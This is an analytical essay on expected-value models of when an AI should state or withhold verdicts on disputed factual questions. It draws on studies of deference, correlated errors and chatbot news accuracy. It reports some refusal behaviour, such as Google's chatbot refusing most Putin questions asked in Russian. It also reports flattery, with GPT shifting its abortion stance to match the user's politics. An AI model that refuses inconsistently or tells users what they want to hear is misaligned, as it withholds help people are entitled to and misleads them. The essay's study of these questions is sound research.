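# When AI Should State or Withhold Verdicts on Disputed Facts: Expected-Value Models

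## The choice between stating and withholding a verdict

When someone asks an AI system whether a disputed claim is true, the system can give a verdict or withhold one. Expected-value models of this choice estimate and compare how many people would end up with a true belief in each case. Suppose a thousand people ask an AI whether a certain food additive causes cancer, and the AI is right about such questions 80% of the time. If it gives no verdict, 600 people will end up with the correct answer and 400 with the wrong one. A correct verdict may lead some of the 400 to drop a false belief, but a wrong one will lead some of the 600 to drop a true one. Whether answering helps depends on these figures and on how readily people believe the AI.

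People disagree about this choice because some think a system that very many people consult should be slower to give conclusions than one person would be. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, warns that nudging users towards the model's own views "could have an outsized effect on society". The document still lets Claude call some things false, but leaves open when it should.

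### Terms

A disputed factual question is one that has a true answer on which a substantial part of the public disagrees. The models allow only two answers and assume that everyone holds one of them, which is a simplification because many people would say they don't know. A question can qualify even if nobody has proved the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of a criminal trial, in which the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but all the available evidence may not settle which. On such questions, an AI will sometimes be wrong even if it reads the evidence perfectly.

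A verdict is an AI's statement that one answer is the correct one. Withholding a verdict means refusing to answer, setting out both sides, or calling the matter unresolved. A careful two-sided essay belongs in the same category as a flat refusal because neither tells the user which answer is right. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal. Refusals can also be inconsistent. Timoneda cites an earlier study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

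Three quantities do most of the work.

- AI accuracy, *a*, is the probability that the AI's verdict is correct on the questions considered.
- Baseline accuracy, *p*, is the probability that a user ends up with the correct answer if the AI withholds its verdict.
- Deference, *d*, is the probability that a user who disagrees with the AI adopts its verdict.

In the example, *a* is 0.8, *p* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.5, so half of the users who disagree with the AI adopt its answer. Using a single *d* assumes that users adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. If they don't, the models need two numbers, *H* for correct verdicts and *F* for wrong ones.

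### Expected value, odds and independence

An expected value is an average weighted by probability: multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the products. A raffle ticket that pays $10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $3, although no ticket ever pays $3. For the thousand users, the possible results of stating a verdict are these:

| | AI right (probability 0.8) | AI wrong (probability 0.2) |
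|---|---|---|
| Users who disagree with the verdict | 400 | 600 |
| Of these, users who adopt it | 200 | 300 |
| Users with the correct answer afterwards | 800 | 300 |

If the AI states its verdict, the expected number of correct users is 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 300 = 700, compared with 600 if it withholds the verdict. Stating it therefore gains an expected 100 correct users per thousand. In general, the expected gain per user is *d* × (*a* − *p*), which here is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

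Odds express a probability as a ratio of successes to failures. An AI that is right with probability 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, and users who are right with probability 0.6 have odds of 3 to 2. A wrong verdict can mislead the 600 users who are already right, while a right verdict can correct only the 400 who are wrong, so each wrong verdict does one and a half times as much harm as a right one does good. But the AI gives four right verdicts for every wrong one, so its verdicts do more good than harm overall. If its odds fell to 3 to 2, an accuracy of 60%, the expected gain (0.6 × 200 users corrected) and the expected loss (0.4 × 300 users misled) would both be 120 and cancel out.

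Two events are independent when learning that one happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Take two users who are each wrong with probability 0.4. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both copied the same newspaper, that probability is 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares independent judgments to separate tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. It also warns that people who never speak to each other can still make dependent errors, because they rely on the same evidence or learned to think about the subject in the same way.

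An AI that everyone consults is an extreme case of such a common cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on errors in AI forecasting, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalizing the worry that when many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

Correlation changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected value. If each of the thousand users had a separate adviser, independent of the others and right 80% of the time, the expected number of correct users would still be 700, and the count would fall between about 675 and 725 in 95 cases out of 100. With one AI advising everyone, the count lands near 800 if the AI is right and near 300 if it is wrong.

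### Judging a policy and judging one verdict

Because 700 is an average that never occurs, it is easy to confuse two calculations. The policy calculation, made before anyone knows whether the verdict is right, gives the average effect of a rule of stating verdicts. Across a hundred questions like the one about the additive, the AI would be right on about 80. It would correct 80 × 200 = 16,000 beliefs and spoil 20 × 300 = 6,000, a net gain of 10,000, or 100 per question. The single-verdict calculation, made afterwards, gives the effect of one particular answer. Everyone received the same answer, so either it was right and 200 people are better off, or it was wrong and 300 are worse off.

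Both calculations are sound, but it is a mistake to use one to rebut the other. A critic who finds that an AI misled 300 people about the additive has not shown that the policy was bad, just as losing a bet at good odds does not show that the bet was foolish. If all that counts is the number of people with a true belief, the average of 700 is the right guide, even for a single question. But a defender who quotes that average can hide something important when the outcome depends on a threshold, such as a majority in a vote, because 800 and 300 fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

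Askell and colleagues recommend the policy view for a related purpose. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The users in this exercise differ mainly in what they intend to do with the information, and the quality of the response is not in doubt. When a fact is disputed, the response itself may be wrong, and if so it is wrong for all 1,000 users, so one also has to imagine a hundred questions. Askell and colleagues come close to the single-verdict view in a passage on when Claude should act on its own initiative, where they note that an AI's errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

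The accuracy *a* also has to be measured on the right kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a human judge who is usually right can be usually wrong on a particular kind of case, such as trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying, because overall accuracy is an average over many kinds. An AI's score on trivia questions is likewise weak evidence of its accuracy on disputed ones, and an accuracy of 80% on disputed questions may also be an average of very different rates. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on 75 of the hundred questions and 50% of the time on the other 25, while users are right 60% of the time on all of them. Stating a verdict then leaves 150 more people with the right answer on each of the 75 questions and 50 fewer on each of the 25. Answering only the 75 would beat answering everything, provided the AI or its developer can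 tell which questions are which.

Another assumption is that every user gets the same verdict. Timoneda tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems, in which the simulated user first mentioned a randomly assigned political identity in passing. On climate change, five of the six systems held the same position for every user. On abortion, which is largely a question of values, OpenAI's GPT changed its position to match the user's politics. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for well-established facts, but less so elsewhere. An AI that agreed with every user on a factual question would neither correct nor mislead anyone, so its effect on beliefs would be much the same as withholding a verdict, unless the agreement stopped people from looking further.

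### Why the baseline is not what users believed before asking

The definition of *p* refers to what users would believe if the AI withheld its verdict, which is different from what they believed before asking. Users who get no verdict may still change their minds after reading the two sides the AI has set out, searching elsewhere, or asking a friend or another AI. Suppose only 500 of the thousand start with the correct answer and the number rises to 600 when the AI declines to judge. Comparing the 700 who are right after a verdict with the original 500 would credit the verdict with a gain of 200, half of which would have happened anyway.

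Mistakenly measuring the AI's effect from users' starting accuracy can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose a weaker AI is right 70% of the time, and 60% of users start with the correct answer but 75% would have it after looking things up themselves. If half of those who would have ended up disagreeing with the AI adopt its answer instead, 725 in a thousand finish with the correct one. That is 125 more than at the start but 25 fewer than if users had been left to look things up, and only the second comparison is relevant to what the AI should do.

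Withholding a verdict can also make people less accurate. If an even-handed survey of a fairly well-settled question leads some users to abandon a correct answer, *p* is lower than their prior accuracy, which strengthens the case for a verdict. *p* can also vary for the same question, since a refusal and a two-sided essay may affect accuracy differently. Askell and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to harmful information when they list "counterfactual impact" among the things that affect how much a harm should weigh, since an answer that anyone could find elsewhere changes less.

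### What the models count

The models count true and false beliefs, and the decisions that depend on them, regardless of how a person came to hold those beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts an old defence of this approach from Plato's *Meno*, that a true belief about which road leads to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge will. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski similarly argues that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. On this view, a correct belief copied from an AI is worth as much as one a person worked out for themselves.

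Plato replied that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief. A traveller who knows the road is less likely to turn back when it seems at first to be heading the wrong way. A user who took the AI's word about the additive might likewise give up the belief at the first clever objection, and a model that only counts correct answers on the day does not measure whether beliefs last. Other philosophers hold that understanding or justification is valuable in its own right. Someone who studies both sides and reaches the wrong conclusion may understand the issue better than someone who repeats the right answer, yet the models count only the second as a success.

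The models also leave out autonomy. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning, but none of *a*, *p* or *d* measures this. The models leave out fairness between parties as well. The net gain is 10,000 correct beliefs whether the 20 wrong verdicts in a hundred are spread evenly or all go against claims that a single party holds dear, though few people in that party would think the two cases equivalent.

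Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, base their standard on fairness alone. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval equal. When 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 issues, answers with a short paragraph for each side lost, on average, less than 10% in approval compared with one-sided answers that agreed with the rater. Stray and colleagues deliberately limit the test to questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", and exclude questions of fact, such as "is climate change occurring?"

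Expected-value models need the opposite restriction, to questions that have a true answer. Without one, a verdict cannot be right or wrong, so *a* and *p* have no meaning. Many political questions include both a factual part and a part that depends on values. The models can handle whether a carbon tax would cut emissions, but whether the cut would be worth the cost to drivers also depends on what one values. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers as well. If they are right, *a* would exist for those questions too, but there would be no agreed answers to measure it against.

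## The expected gain or loss for one user

The formula *d* × (*a* − *p*) holds only if people adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. We can derive a formula without that restriction by listing every possible outcome for one user and one question.

### The four cases

Without the verdict, the user would be either right or wrong, and the AI's verdict is also either right or wrong, which gives four combinations. We assume for now that the user's errors and the AI's are independent, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two separate probabilities. The numbers below use *a* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.6.

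| User without the verdict | AI's verdict | Probability | Change in the user's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *pa* = 0.48 | None |
| Right | Wrong | *p*(1 − *a*) = 0.12 | Falls by *F* |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − *p*)*a* = 0.32 | Rises by *H* |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = 0.08 | None |

The user's answer doesn't change when the user and the AI agree. If both are wrong, they have made the same mistake, since there are only two possible answers. The user may become more confident, but the formula doesn't include confidence. Any expected gain or loss therefore comes from disagreement, which is also where researchers measure how far people rely on AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The paper calls switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong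 one "over-reliance", and switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "correct AI reliance". *F* and *H* are, respectively, the rates at which users make these switches when they have the opportunity.

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives the general formula:

change in accuracy = *aH*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *a*)*Fp*

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.32*H* − 0.12*F*. If *H* and *F* are both 0.5, the change is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, as in the food-additive example.

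When *H* and *F* both equal *d*, the formula becomes *d* × (*a* − *ap* − *p* + *ap*), which simplifies to *d* × (*a* − *p*). Deference then affects only the size of the effect, and the sign of *a* − *p* determines whether it is a gain or a loss. Suppose an AI is right 55% of the time and its users 60%. If a fifth of the users who disagree with the AI adopt its answer, the number of correct users falls by 10 per thousand. If a more persuasive version gets four fifths of them to adopt its answer, the number falls by 40 per thousand.

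Where *a* and *p* are close, more deference therefore helps very little on average. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment with this result. People checked claims on which the AI was at most 62% confident, and saw its output in various forms. Some forms helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Overall, people were no more accurate with these forms than without them.

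### Break-even accuracy

Stating a verdict does better than withholding it when *aH*(1 − *p*) is greater than (1 − *a*)*Fp*. Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)*H*(1 − *p*) turns this into a condition on odds:

*a*/(1 − *a*) > (*F*/*H*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

On the left are the AI's odds of being right. On the right are the users' odds, multiplied by how readily they adopt wrong verdicts compared with right ones. Only the ratio of *F* to *H* matters here, so halving both leaves the break-even accuracy where it was. For users who would be right 60% of the time, with odds of 1.5, three values of the ratio give these results:

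| *F*/*H* | Odds the AI needs | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.20/0.34, about 0.59 | 0.88 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 69% |

The middle row uses adoption rates that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated from ten datasets. People adopted 34% of the right verdicts that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 users are right to begin with, a right verdict corrects 34% of the other 400, or 136, and a wrong one misleads 20% of the 600, or 120. At an accuracy of 47%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both about 64 users, so an AI slightly more accurate than that could help these users on average despite being wrong more often than right. I would not rely on this row for a very inaccurate AI, because the people in those datasets were responding to systems that were right 77% of the time on average, and they might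 be less discerning or less interested if the advice were worse.

The bottom row describes users who find the AI's errors more convincing than its correct answers. This could happen if the AI errs mostly on questions where people feel least sure, or if the wrong answer sounds more natural. Suppose that when the AI contradicts them, users adopt 45% of its wrong verdicts and 30% of its right ones. An AI that is right 65% of the time, and so more accurate than its users, would still leave about 17 fewer users per thousand with the correct answer. All three rows give equal weight to the harm of misleading a user and the benefit of correcting one. If misleading is worse, the break-even accuracy rises.

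### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

People and AI systems learn from much of the same material, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Without that assumption, the formula needs the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement themselves:

change in accuracy = *H* × P(user wrong, AI right) − *F* × P(user right, AI wrong)

If *H* and *F* are equal, shared errors don't affect the average. The AI's accuracy (*a*) and the user's accuracy (*p*) both include the cases in which both are right, so those cases cancel when *p* is subtracted from *a*. However much the errors overlap, *a* − *p* therefore equals the share of cases in which only the AI is right minus the share in which only the user is right. The change is still *d* × (*a* − *p*).

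Overlap does matter when users can tell good verdicts from bad. Let *x* be the probability that the user is right and the AI wrong. The probability of the opposite disagreement is then *x* + *a* − *p*, and the formula becomes

change in accuracy = *H*(*a* − *p*) + (*H* − *F*)*x*

The first term is the accuracy users would gain or lose if they adopted every opposing verdict at the rate *H*. The second is the accuracy they keep by adopting wrong verdicts less often than correct ones. The second term applies only when users are right and the AI is wrong, which happens less often when they share errors. Suppose the AI is right 50% of the time, users are right 60% of the time, and the adoption rates are 34% and 20%. If errors are independent, *x* is 0.30 and a verdict raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. If overlapping errors halve *x* to 0.15, the verdict lowers accuracy by 1.3 points. The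 break-even accuracy of 47% therefore also depends on errors being independent.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, provide data on how much human and AI errors overlap. They gave GPT-5-mini and people recruited online the same questions, drawn from tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, long-document reading and deception detection. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15.5% of the questions, but the actual figure was 8.9%.

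Some of that overlap arises because certain tests were hard for both people and the AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, people scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%, while both scored above 80% on a test of spotting hidden agendas. If errors were independent within each test, the figure would be about 12%, so differences in difficulty between tests account for roughly half of the gap. The rest arises because people and the AI tended to get the same questions wrong within a test. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar pattern in everyday reasoning problems, where changing a single word could raise accuracy for both people and language models, or lower it for both.

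Overlap between the user's errors and the AI's reduces the gain only slightly when the AI is much more accurate than the user. With adoption rates of 34% and 20%, a verdict would raise accuracy on Xu and colleagues' questions by about 7.7 points, compared with 8.6 if errors were independent. Overlap also varies by subject. In the hidden-agenda test, people caught attempts at social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats, so each was often right when the other was wrong.

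### Averages over many questions

Accuracy and deference both vary from question to question, and their averages can mislead if the two vary together. Suppose that *H* and *F* are equal on any one question, but that *d*, *a* and *p* differ between questions. The average change is then

mean of *d* × mean of (*a* − *p*) + covariance of *d* and (*a* − *p*)

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here it is negative when people defer most on the questions where the AI can help them least.

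In the earlier example of a hundred questions, users are right 60% of the time, while the AI is right 90% of the time on 75 questions and 50% on the other 25. Suppose users are wary where the AI is strong, adopting 10% of opposing verdicts, and trusting where it is weak, adopting 90%. The number of correct users per thousand then rises by 30 on each of the 75 questions and falls by 90 on each of the 25, so the total gain and the total loss are both 2,250. Multiplying the average deference of 30% by the AI's average lead of 20 points gives a gain of 60 users per thousand on each question, but the covariance term is −60 and cancels it. If users adopted only 5% of opposing verdicts on the 75 questions, the total would be negative, even though the AI is far more accurate than they are on average.

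That pattern is extreme, since the gain disappears only when deference is nine times as high where it hurts as where it helps. In ordinary use the covariance may well be positive, because people have reason to defer most on subjects they know little about, and an AI that knows those subjects has its largest lead there. The danger is in questions that are difficult for the AI too but that it still answers fluently.

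Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, deliberately chose six questions that their language model got wrong almost every time. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% correctly and people with it 9.2%. For an AI that is never right, the general formula reduces to −*Fp*, so the fall of 18.3 points implies that about two thirds of those who would have been right ended up wrong. Several newer models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how often AI advice lowers accuracy. But a small group of such questions can have a large effect on average accuracy. An AI that raised accuracy by 2 points on nine questions out of ten and lowered it by 18.3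 on the tenth would leave its users very slightly worse off overall.

One remedy is to decide question by question whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found in a large experiment that people made better decisions with an algorithm that advised them only when it was likely to help than with one that always advised them. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, formalized this idea. For each case, their system estimates how likely its advice is to be right and how likely this particular person is to accept it if they disagree, then withholds the advice when the expected effect is harmful. They also count the time a person spends resolving the disagreement, so advice must be more accurate than it would need to be to break even on decision quality alone. On their account, a less accurate AI can be the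 better adviser if it does well on the cases the person tends to get wrong.

Withholding some verdicts may also change how people treat the others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on personal finance decisions that compared an AI that always gave advice with one that stayed silent on some decisions. The researchers chose those decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from the experience of selective advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they got, apparently because weighing fewer recommendations was less tiring. Other participants tended to accept less.

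A modest change in deference could determine which policy does better. With deference at 50% throughout, answering all hundred questions yields a net 10,000 correct beliefs per thousand users, and answering only the 75 strong ones yields 11,250. But if silence on the other 25 made users less trusting and lowered deference on the 75 to below about 44%, the selective policy would do worse than answering everything.

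### What happened in ten datasets

Berger and colleagues used the general formula to explain real decisions. They call *H* the "hit rate" and *F* the "false alarm rate". Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors diagnosed skin cancer and growths in the colon. Other participants judged whether videos were deepfakes, headlines were true, hotel reviews were genuine, beer and book reviews were positive, and offenders would be arrested again. In each dataset, people made some decisions with AI advice and some without.

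The AI was right in 77% of cases on average. In 21% of all cases, it was right and contradicted the person, who adopted its answer 34% of the time. In 13% of all cases, it was wrong and contradicted the person, who kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. People mostly kept their original answers and were only somewhat more willing to switch when the AI was right.

Berger and colleagues describe this behaviour with signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is that the AI's advice is correct. *H* and *F* each depend on both discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. The theory separates the two using *z*, which converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Discrimination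 is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and response bias is minus the average of *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*).

For rates of 34% and 20%, discrimination is about 0.43. It would be zero if people adopted right and wrong advice equally often, and about 2 if they adopted 84% of the right advice and 16% of the wrong. Response bias is about 0.63, where a positive value means a tendency to reject advice. Weak discrimination and this tendency both reduce accuracy, but the tendency may be easier to fix. If people had been neutral about accepting advice, with the same discrimination, they would have adopted about 59% of right opposing advice and 41% of wrong. The formula then gives a gain of about 7 points.

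With the actual rates, it gives

0.21 × 0.34 − 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.071 − 0.026 = 0.045

or about 4.5 points. Another route to the same quantity gives a smaller number. Berger and colleagues also report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Their figures imply that advice raised people's accuracy by 5.5 points in the former and lowered it by 5.3 in the latter. Weighted by 77% and 23%, that is a gain of 4.2 points and a loss of 1.2, or about 3 points net.

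The discrepancy most likely comes from the assumption that people never change their answer after agreeing with the AI. Berger and colleagues take this assumption from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), along with the practice of measuring reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. But people do change their minds. In the colonoscopy studies, doctors judged the same videos again at least two weeks later, and some would have given a different diagnosis with or without an AI. Switching after agreeing with a correct AI can only make a person less accurate, which shrinks the gain, while switching after agreeing with a wrong AI can only make them more accurate, which shrinks the loss. Both are smaller in the second calculation.

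Berger and colleagues' method of estimating adoption rates may add to the gap. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers could not observe individuals changing their minds. They inferred adoption by comparing the two groups, and where the advised group had moved away from the AI's answer, they recorded zero adoption instead of a negative number, which raises the average rates. The 3-point figure is the better estimate of advice's effect on accuracy because it comes from comparing the answers people gave and does not depend on inferred adoption rates.

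Berger and colleagues also tested an alternative to advice. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. This did better than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice adopted its answer. The tie-breaker also sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but those were less common.

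Putting these two rates into the formula gives 0.21 × 0.71 − 0.13 × 0.53, a gain of 8 points over one person working alone. The separate accuracy figures give a gain of 8.3 points. The two results nearly match this time. This supports the explanation above, because under this procedure nobody can change an answer after agreement.

Shared errors limited the gain even here. The tie-breaker was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, whereas a fully independent tie-breaker would have been right equally often in both situations. In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the procedure can beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people only if people and the AI are about equally accurate and their judgments do not overlap too much. The procedure also needs a second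 person in 20% to 49% of cases, and someone asking a chatbot a question at home may not have one. Such a user could still write down an answer before reading the AI's, and treat a disagreement as a reason to ask somebody else.

Most of these AI systems were specialised classifiers. Chatbots can argue for their answers, so they may produce different rates. Only the headlines dataset used a chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, and it was often unsure about headlines that were true. Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong in that dataset were withheld.

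### Deference and legitimate authority

The comparison between *a* and *p* resembles a test in political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) defends the service conception, on which authorities are justified by the service they do for the people under them. Its central condition, as *The Service Conception* explains, is that a person acts more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by not following it. For example, a patient already has reasons to take a safe dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist has authority about the dose if the patient would act more in line with those reasons by following the pharmacist's instructions than by guessing. Raz adds that people must be able to know that the authority meets the condition, a requirement that Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

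Raz was writing about what people should do. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski applied the idea to what they should believe, and counted even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities in the basic sense. For a question with a true answer, the condition is met when a user would be more likely to be right by adopting every verdict (probability *a*) than by ignoring them all (probability *p*), that is, when *a* > *p*.

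Meeting the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a verdict to help, because real users fall somewhere between those extremes. If users adopt verdicts at the rates found in the ten datasets, and their errors are independent of the AI's, an AI that is right 50% of the time helps users who are right 60% of the time, even though deferring to it completely would make them less accurate. If wrong verdicts are one and a half times as persuasive as right ones, an AI that is right 65% of the time harms the same users, who would do better to defer to it completely.

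Raz holds that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange calls the corresponding view about AI systems reliable enough to count as authorities "AI Preemptionism." *Against Deference to Authority* objects to Raz's view that, if the aim is to get better results, an automatic habit of obeying the state that people can still break is likely to work better than deference that rules out acting on their own reasons. Applied to an AI, this means a user should normally accept its verdicts but reject one that is plainly wrong.

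A defender of full deference can reply that people are bad at recognising which verdicts to reject. In the ten datasets, full deference would have raised accuracy by 8 points, because only the AI was right in 21% of cases and only the person was right in 13%. People gained 3 to 4.5 points by using their own judgment about when to accept advice. To beat full deference, they would have had to reject wrong opposing verdicts at more than 1.6 times the rate at which they rejected right ones (21 divided by 13). They rejected 80% of the wrong ones and 66% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.2.

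The reply holds for people who overrule the AI as freely as these did, but the objection is that users should overrule it in rare cases. A user who rejected 10% of the wrong opposing verdicts and 2% of the right ones would gain about 8.9 points, slightly more than by always deferring.

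## How accurate AI is on disputed questions

The AI systems in those ten datasets were right 77% of the time, but most of these systems judged medical images, videos or reviews. Some of the main tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to measuring how often chatbots give correct verdicts on the disputed questions people ask them, but none measures exactly that.

The share of long answers that contain no errors is a poor substitute for *a*, as is a score on trivia. Suppose someone asks whether the food additive causes cancer, and the AI correctly says that it doesn't but gets the year of a study wrong. That answer counts as a failure, while one that accurately surveys both sides but withholds a verdict counts as a success.

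### Same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on news only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they took stories from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. An AI model wrote 25 questions a day for each service, each with five possible answers. Every chatbot could search the web and answered all 2,100 questions.

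On average, the chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6%, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead may not mean much.

Choosing among five options is easier than answering from scratch. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the questions both ways, and accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use for news questions, because people rarely give a chatbot a list of answers. It may understate accuracy on yes-or-no disputes, where the question already contains the two possible answers.

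The researchers also tried questions with a false premise. One asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, although the article it was based on described the nine people who died. The researchers added a sixth answer option to each question, that there was too little information to answer. Four chatbots that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions fell to 70% (Grok 4), 55% (Gemini 3 Pro), 46% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 19% (GPT-5). GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

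People often raise disputed facts this way, for example by asking why the government approved an additive that causes cancer. A chatbot's accuracy on neutrally worded questions may therefore overstate its *a*. But the researchers wrote their test questions to trick the chatbots, used only a hundred per model, and warn against treating the results as a measure of everyday accuracy.

Hardly any of the questions in the main test were in dispute. Examples include which city would host a round of peace talks and when a Turkish district had separated from its neighbour. Over 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. Accuracy on the North American questions fell by 31 to 46 points when search was switched off. The audit is therefore good evidence of how well chatbots find a reported fact, but in many disputes both sides have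 already read the same reports and disagree about what they show.

### Errors in long answers

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to the ones people argue about. About half of its 3,135 prompts came from Reddit, social media and other forums, and experts or AI models wrote the rest. In May 2026 the researchers put the prompts to four chatbots with web search. AI judges calibrated against human experts then split each answer into claims and checked them.

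| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Forum AI, the company behind the NewsBench benchmark, reports in *Introducing NewsBench* that about 30% of 12,542 answers contained an error. For questions about elections, the share was nearly 36%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

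The 36% figure for election questions is the share of the chatbots' answers that contained at least one false claim, not the share that gave the wrong verdict. Answers with more claims are more likely to contain an error. If each claim in a 17-claim answer from Claude were false with probability 4.3%, independently of the others, 1 − 0.957¹⁷ or about 53% of such answers would contain an error. The actual share was 41%, because false claims tended to occur in the same answers. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but slightly more of its answers contained an error, partly because its answers were longer.

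Much of what an answer contains is background that nobody disputes, so the last column doesn't imply that *a* is between 96% and 99% either. In one answer, Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. In another, Claude attributed two quotations to a member of Congress who had died months earlier. The error about premiums could reverse a verdict on whether they had soared, but the misattributed quotations probably wouldn't change most verdicts. To measure *a* from these answers, someone would have to identify the claim that states the verdict and score only that claim.

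The scoring rules also make an AI look more accurate than it is on disputed questions. The experts called a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and otherwise called it true, even where people could legitimately disagree. The AI judges were stricter and rejected some claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were correct or involved a real ambiguity.

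### Claims that fact-checkers have judged

Fact-checkers publish verdicts on claims that somebody has disputed. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the American fact-checker PolitiFact. Each answer had to be one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or a statement that the model lacked information.

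The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores on the six labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model was right when it used a label with the share of claims deserving that label that it found. Standard models without search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and built-in reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini but didn't help Google's models. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best models reached about 0.9.

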